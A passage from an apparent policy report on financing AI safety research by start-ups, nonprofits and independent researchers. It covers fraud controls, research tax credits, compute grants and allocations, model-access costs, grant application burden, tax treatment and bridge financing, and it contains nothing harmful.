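| Start-up, certain detection | $200,000 | $200,000 | 100% | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Large laboratory | $200,000 | $200,000 | 30% | $1 billion | $120,000 | Yes |
| Large laboratory, more checks | $200,000 | $200,000 | 60% | $1 billion | $240,000 | No |
| Start-up, one instalment | $20,000 | $20,000 | 60% | $50,000 | $24,000 | No |

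More checks or higher fines prevent abuse by large laboratories, but with start-ups the government has to reduce how much money it could lose at any one time.

The calculation leaves out conscience and the threat of prison, which stop many people from cheating. The government could also make founders personally liable, which would let it collect from their own assets. But honest founders might then stay away for fear of losing their homes over a disputed definition. Heavy fines can also deter honest applicants. If officials wrongly reject 2% of honest claims, and each rejected claimant loses the subsidy and is fined three times its value, a nonprofit with $1 million in reserves faces an average loss of $16,000 on a $200,000 award.

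### Remedies and their cost to honest applicants

| Remedy | What it prevents | Burden on an honest small applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Late disputes about whether a project counts | An application and a wait before the work starts |
| Instalments | Losing the whole award to one cheat | A short report before each payment |
| Paying the compute provider | Spending the money on something else | Very little, though the choice of provider may be narrower |
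| Usage records | Claims for compute that nobody used | Very little if the provider supplies them |
| Published outputs | Projects with nothing to show | Time to write up the work, and possible loss of trade secrets |
| Random audits | False claims that look plausible on paper | Nothing for most applicants, but weeks of work for a few |

**Advance approval** mainly protects honest applicants. Research Money's *AG takes hard line against processes and administration of SR&ED tax credit* reports that Canada's Auditor General criticised the replacement research credit in 2000 for unclear rules, inconsistent decisions and documented cases of unfairness. A start-up may not survive a rejection that comes after it has spent the money. The programme still needs to check later that the work took place. It should also set a deadline for officials to decide, because a three-month wait would cost the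 start-up $300,000 in salaries if its researchers had nothing else to do.

**Instalments** limit the loss from cheating. If officials catch a cheat after the first of ten $20,000 payments, the cheat gets only a tenth of the award. The report for each payment has to be short, because ten reports that took a researcher two days each would use up a month of working time.

**Paying the compute provider directly** gives founders no cash to misuse and means they don't have to pay for compute upfront. The remaining risks are that the founder resells the processor time, or that the provider bills for unused hours and shares the money with the founder. Officials can monitor a few providers (India's scheme has 14) more easily than hundreds of developers. But this approach doesn't help with salaries, which are 60% of the start-up's spending.

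**Usage records** show which account used which processors, when and for how long. They can disprove claims about how much computing a developer used. At $4.89 an hour, $200,000 should buy about 41,000 processor-hours. If the records show 4,000, either the bill or the claim is wrong. Records may also show whether a developer was training a model or running a finished one.

A reviewer cannot tell from usage records what the compute was for. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can use the same processors for the same time as training it to write better advertisements. A safety researcher may even train a model to lie in order to test a lie detector, which would look alarming without an explanation. To judge the purpose of the work, a reviewer needs the code, the training data and the results, and a start-up will want strict confidentiality before sharing them. Even then, the reviewer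 does not learn how the developer used the compute it bought with its own money.

ARI argues that requiring **published outputs** would let third parties assess whether its credit was paying for meaningful research. Experts can see whether a paper describes a serious experiment, and would notice if a company published the same result twice. A start-up with a method to protect could give reviewers a full confidential report and publish a summary. However, this check comes after the research is done, and a sound paper can still describe capability research rather than safety work.

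**Random audits** are the only remedy here that measures how much abuse the others miss. According to TaxWatch, losses from the British reliefs were nearly four times HMRC's original estimate. Suppose a programme pays $100,000 each to 500 start-ups and audits a tenth of them. If each audit costs the programme and the start-up a combined $20,000, all the audits together cost $1 million, or 2% of the money paid out. Finding five false claims in the 50 audits would suggest that 10% of all claims are false, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

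Audits at that rate are a weak deterrent by themselves. If audits expose 80% of the false claims they examine, the chance of detection is 8%, well below the 60% in the instalment example. Routine checks of bills and usage records would have to make up most of the difference. The random sample should also include large laboratories, since one of them could gain more by relabelling a single project as safety work than all 500 start-ups receive together.

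## What do the designs mean for a start-up, a nonprofit laboratory and an independent researcher?

Small developers need processors, access to the leading companies' models, and staff. Each kind of subsidy pays for only some of these, so the most generous programme may not be the most useful.

### Processors or people?

Academic researchers have less compute than their projects could use. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use four processors for days at a time. Of those surveyed, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their institution's machines three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a processor, and longer before conference deadlines.

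Four processors are enough for a lot of research. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine costing about $85,000, with four of Nvidia's older A100 processors, could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. Frontier models are out of reach because they cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

But more researchers would spend extra money first on staff than on compute. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of US researchers, with 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If their project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data. A shortage of compute had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes in the previous two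 years, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

The survey predates ChatGPT, so the share of researchers who would put compute first may be higher now. Those who already used a lot of compute were the most worried about getting enough. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, warns that large-scale public compute could therefore widen existing inequalities. Most respondents said grant funding would be useful to them.

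Salaries also make up most of the cost of a typical project. Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on large general-purpose models for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days, and the median accepted paper used four processors. Four people working full time on $120,000 a year would earn about $162,000 over that time. Four B200 processors running day and night at $4.89 an hour each would cost about $58,000. Free compute would cover about a quarter of the combined cost, though the share would be larger for a university group staffed by PhD students.

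Experienced people are especially hard to find in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of material collected in April 2026, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year, but senior researchers who could supervise them are scarce, as are research managers and heads of operations. Although the review relies partly on unpublished data and interviews, it suggests that a new nonprofit could win a large compute allocation and have nobody to run the project.

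These surveys cover start-ups and independent researchers poorly. Only 17 of Gelles and colleagues' respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and Khandelwal and colleagues asked only academics. Published papers do not supply the missing information. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 13,921 papers on language technology and found that only 38.5% gave both the processor model and the number of processors. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more processors than the paper reported, often for experiments it left out.

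### Access to other companies' models

A group that tests leading models pays for every answer. CUNY AI Lab, at the City University of New York, lists July 2026 prices of $25 per million output tokens (pieces of words) for Claude Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5. Generating 400 million tokens with Opus would cost $10,000, not counting input.

Tests of AI agents use far more compute. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, at about $9,500. A study that ran six models three times each would cost more than $150,000, or most of a $200,000 grant. Single runs are cheaper but can mislead. On another test, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when agents had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

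*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) found that funders rarely design grants to pay for access to commercial models, although NSF and the Department of Energy have begun partnerships that cover it. A funder could save money by requiring recipients to publish the full records of their tests, since several groups often pay to run the same tests.

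Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and CUNY runs them for its staff and graduate students on a fixed budget. They also allow experiments that paid access does not. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, points out that companies sell answers from their models but keep the models themselves. However, open-weight models are no substitute for a particular closed model when researchers want to study how it behaves.

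Money cannot buy some kinds of access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with an unreleased model, and often share one connection with a usage limit. AI companies grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". A subsidy cannot lift the usage limit, but it can make sure that a group has money ready when the model arrives. Grant competitions that take months to decide are too slow for tests that must start at short notice.

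### Who can get what

The table compares the main designs for the four recipients introduced at the beginning. Costs and delays come from the earlier examples.

| Design | Start-up | Nonprofit laboratory | University group | Independent researcher | Share of cost covered | Delay before payment | Money needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US payroll offset | Yes | No | No | Only with employees | 4.6% of the start-up's research | At least 15 months from the first spending | The whole cost |
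| British research refund | Yes | No | No | No | About 27% of research | Over a year from the first spending | The whole cost |
| Canadian research refund | Yes | No | No | Yes, at about 6% | 35% of research | Over a year from the first spending | The whole cost |
| 25% credit with direct pay (not in force) | Yes | Yes | Through the university | If the law admits individuals | 25% of research | Over a year from the first spending | The whole cost |
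| Free compute allocation | In Europe; in the US, only with a federal grant | In the US | Yes | Rarely | All approved hours, or 15% of the start-up's compute bill | None, after a wait for access | Nothing for approved hours |
| Indian compute discount | Yes | Not among the listed users | Yes | Yes | Up to 40% of compute | None | The other 60%, as bills arrive |
| Canadian compute fund | Yes | No | No | No | Up to two-thirds of compute | About two months after each quarterly claim | $333,000 before the first refund |
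| British safety grant | Only for non-commercial work | Yes | Yes | Through a host | All eligible costs | About two months after each month of work | Three months' costs |
| Deduction from a levy on large developers | No | No | No | No | Nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The start-up has the most options. The nonprofit laboratory depends on grants and allocations. The independent researcher can use very little without a host, an employer or a registered company.

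Only the grant and the research credits pay for salaries. Allocations and compute programmes pay for processors, but generally not for access to someone else's model. The US research credit is also a doubtful way to recover model fees, because its rules cover renting computers, and paying for a model's output may not count as renting one.

Eligibility does not guarantee access. NSF's ACCESS programme gives researchers time on national machines and approves small requests quickly. Even so, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on these national resources from 2014 to 2023. The current ACCESS award ends in 2027. NSF has given $35 million to a new operations centre for the NAIRR, but how the permanent version will run is not yet settled.

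Private allocations can be just as hard to get. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has offered safety researchers free use of a cluster of 256 A100s, which suits their needs better than most public programmes do. But its undated form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed to new applicants and described the cluster as primarily for professors.

Some developers would do better to buy a machine than to rent one with a subsidy. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving the same capacity from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. If a programme repaid two-thirds of the rental, the developer would still pay about $217,000. These are 2024 prices, and an owner also pays for electricity and repairs. Renting makes more sense for a start-up that needs many processors for a month, but a laboratory that needs eight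 all year might prefer a grant for equipment.

Interface's *Making Public Compute Work for Applied AI Startups* (2026), a policy brief on Poland, argues that governments should ask who needs public compute and in what form. Safety work may often need a single grant that covers a modest machine, model access and a research manager.

### When does a claim cost more than it pays?

Entitlements pay everyone who meets the rules, but claiming them takes work. Suppose a claim costs $15,000 in fees and staff time, and the credit pays 10% of research spending. The developer breaks even at:

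$15,000 ÷ 10% = $150,000

Below that, the claim loses money. The table applies the same cost to other designs.

| Support | Share of research spending paid | Spending needed to recover $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian refund | 35% | $43,000 |
| 25% refundable credit | 25% | $60,000 |
| US payroll offset, start-up with more staff | 4.6% | About $330,000 |
| US payroll offset, compute-heavy start-up | 1.5% | About $980,000 |

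The start-up with more staff spends $2 million on research and saves $91,800 in payroll tax, so its claim is clearly worthwhile. The compute-heavy company spends the same amount but saves only $30,600, and preparing the claim would cost half of that. An independent researcher who spends $20,000 a year would get $5,000 from a 25% credit, so a claim would be worth making only if it took a short form and a few hours.

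Risk and delay raise the break-even point. If officials reject one claim in five, the 10% credit pays 8% on average, and the developer must spend $187,500 to break even. Officials could lower the break-even point by allowing a simple claim for small sums, based on payroll records and invoices from approved compute providers.

Good data on what these claims cost small AI developers are hard to find, and the cost may be rising. In January 2026, two KPMG tax specialists noted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* that no official guidance explained how the US research credit applies when AI writes the code. They suggested that companies keep records of the prompts they tried, the AI suggestions they rejected and the tests that failed. KPMG sells advice on such claims, so it has an interest in recommending thorough records. If ten engineers earning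 $120,000 each spent an hour a week on these records, their time would cost about $29,000 a year, almost a third of the start-up's payroll saving.

Grants have the opposite problem, because most applicants do the work and receive nothing. The Alignment Project shows roughly how much time this takes. Assume that each of its 800 first applications took three working days, and that each of the 101 shortlisted teams had one person on the full proposal for four weeks:

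800 × 3 + 101 × 20 = 4,420 working days

That is about 74 days for each of the 60 awards. At a salary of $150,000, that time costs about $42,500 per award, or 7% of the average grant. Teams that won nothing did more than two-thirds of the work.

A university can spread the cost of an unsuccessful application over many others, but a small laboratory pays for it out of its reserves. Allen and Taufer note that the overheads universities collect on successful grants do not reimburse the effort they put into unsuccessful ones. They also report that NSF's funding rate fell from 26% to 19% in fiscal year 2025, so a researcher now needs, on average, more than five applications to win one award, up from fewer than four.

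Short forms matter even more for small grants. If a programme offered independent researchers $10,000 grants, funded one applicant in 13 and required three days' work per application, the applicants' combined time would be worth about $22,500 for every $10,000 awarded. A lottery among eligible applicants with a one-page form would waste much less time.

### Rules for combining support

Winning one subsidy can reduce another. A grant usually reduces the spending that qualifies for a research credit, so in the earlier example an $800,000 grant left the start-up only $600,000 better off. But under the US payroll offset, a grant that paid for all the start-up's compute every year would reduce its yearly saving by only $7,800.

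Britain's research relief now covers grant-funded spending, for accounting periods that began in April 2024 or later. But a grant still counts as income, so it reduces the loss that the company can exchange for cash. An £800,000 grant could reduce the £539,400 refund in the earlier example by up to £116,000.

Grant agreements normally forbid a recipient to charge the same cost to two funders, but two funders can pay for different parts of the same project. A nonprofit laboratory could use a public grant for salaries, donated credits for model access and a free allocation of processor time. Before signing the grant agreement, the laboratory should ask any donor who has already paid for one of those salaries to move the money to another purpose.

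Under the EU's *de minimis* rule, a member state can give a company up to €300,000 over three years without seeking approval from the European Commission. Companies in the same group share the limit. If a start-up has already received €250,000 from national programmes and applies for an €80,000 compute voucher, the agency can reduce the voucher to €50,000 or try to fit it under another exemption, which usually limits the share of the cost that public money can cover. Money that the EU itself awards and controls is not state aid, so it does not count towards the limit. These rules generally do not apply to a nonprofit that only does independent research and publishes it, but they may apply to one that also sells testing services.

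**Tax on grants.** In the United States, a government grant to a company is generally taxable income. A start-up that spends the grant on research in the same year can usually deduct the cost and owe no extra tax. But if the money arrives in December and the work begins in January, a company that otherwise broke even could owe $42,000 on a $200,000 grant, or $8,400 if it had enough old losses to cancel 80% of the income. It could carry the next year's loss forward, but it would have to pay the tax first.

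An independent researcher usually owes income tax on a research grant, while a tax-exempt laboratory normally does not. A researcher who runs the research as a business, receives $60,000 and spends $20,000 of it on compute also owes about $5,700 in self-employment tax on the remaining $40,000.

### Paying the bills while waiting

Lenders in Britain, Canada and Australia advance money to companies that expect a research refund. Suppose a Canadian start-up expects C$700,000 and a lender advances 75% of it for ten months at 15% a year. The company gets C$525,000 early and pays about C$66,000 in interest, or 9% of the refund. The larger danger is that officials reject part of the claim. If they approved only half, the company would receive C$350,000 but owe about C$591,000.

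The US payroll offset is harder to borrow against because it never produces a cheque that a lender could collect, and it disappears if the company stops paying wages. A young nonprofit may struggle to find a bank that will lend to it, even against a signed grant agreement. A donor could instead give the laboratory an interest-free loan of the $60,000 it needs under the British grant terms, and reuse the money when the project ends.

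A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts grants on behalf of a person or project without a legal entity of its own. It handles the accounts and reports, may employ the researcher, and keeps a percentage of the grant as its fee. At 8%, the fee on a $60,000 grant would be $4,800, which is often less of a burden than founding and running a charity for one project.

The sponsor legally controls the money, so the researcher depends on its judgement and its finances. If the sponsor disputes an expense or closes, the work may stop. Sponsorship also does not always prevent late payment, because a sponsor with little cash may not pay the researcher until the funder has paid the sponsor.

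Cloud companies give start-ups and researchers credits to attract future customers, and chipmakers donate computing time. Granted AI's *AI Compute Grants in 2026* lists an Nvidia programme that offers academics up to 30,000 hours on H100 processors. On the earlier assumption that an H100 is half as fast as a B200, the full 30,000 hours are worth about $73,000. The programme's listed subjects include robotics and mobile networks, but not AI safety.

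The credits are free, but switching providers when they run out may be expensive. If moving a developer's software takes $17,000 of an engineer's time and saves 50 cents per processor-hour, the move saves money only if the developer will use more than 34,000 processor-hours. The start-up, which uses 164,000 hours a year, would recover the cost in about eleven weeks. A small laboratory that used 10,000 hours a year would need more than three years and would probably stay with its provider.

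Dependence can also affect a safety laboratory's research. A laboratory that relies on credits from a company whose models it tests has reason to soften its criticism, since it needs to keep both the credits and its access to the models. It could reduce this pressure by taking credits from several companies, or by asking a public funder to pay for tests of its largest donor's models.

Selling shares avoids interest, but it can cost the founders far more than a loan if the company succeeds. In the earlier example, $200,000 bought a tenth of a company valued at $2 million. If the founders later sold the company for $20 million and had issued no more shares, that tenth would be worth $2 million. By comparison, it cost the start-up only $23,000 a year to borrow the amount that the Canadian compute fund owed it. Selling shares is still safer when the refund is uncertain, because a company that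 fails does not have to repay its investors. Nonprofits and independent researchers have no shares to sell.

In July 2026, Nvidia announced a revenue-sharing scheme that lets cloud companies obtain large numbers of its processors without paying the full cost upfront. Nvidia receives its normal revenue from the processors, then a share of what the cloud company earns by renting them out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*). It also offers credit support, which generally means helping a borrower satisfy its lenders. Nvidia says that even long-term commitments from customers have often not been enough to secure loans for compute.

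The deal is with the cloud companies, not with start-ups, despite the article's title. A start-up gains only if its provider uses the scheme to add capacity, accept shorter contracts or let customers pay later. It may also bear some of the cost. If Nvidia took 10% of rental revenue and the cloud company raised its prices to make up for it, the start-up's $800,000 bill would rise by about $89,000, unless the extra processors pushed market prices down by more. The cloud company also becomes more dependent on Nvidia, which would both supply it and share in its revenue. A start-up that wants to use another maker's chips may then have fewer places to rent them.
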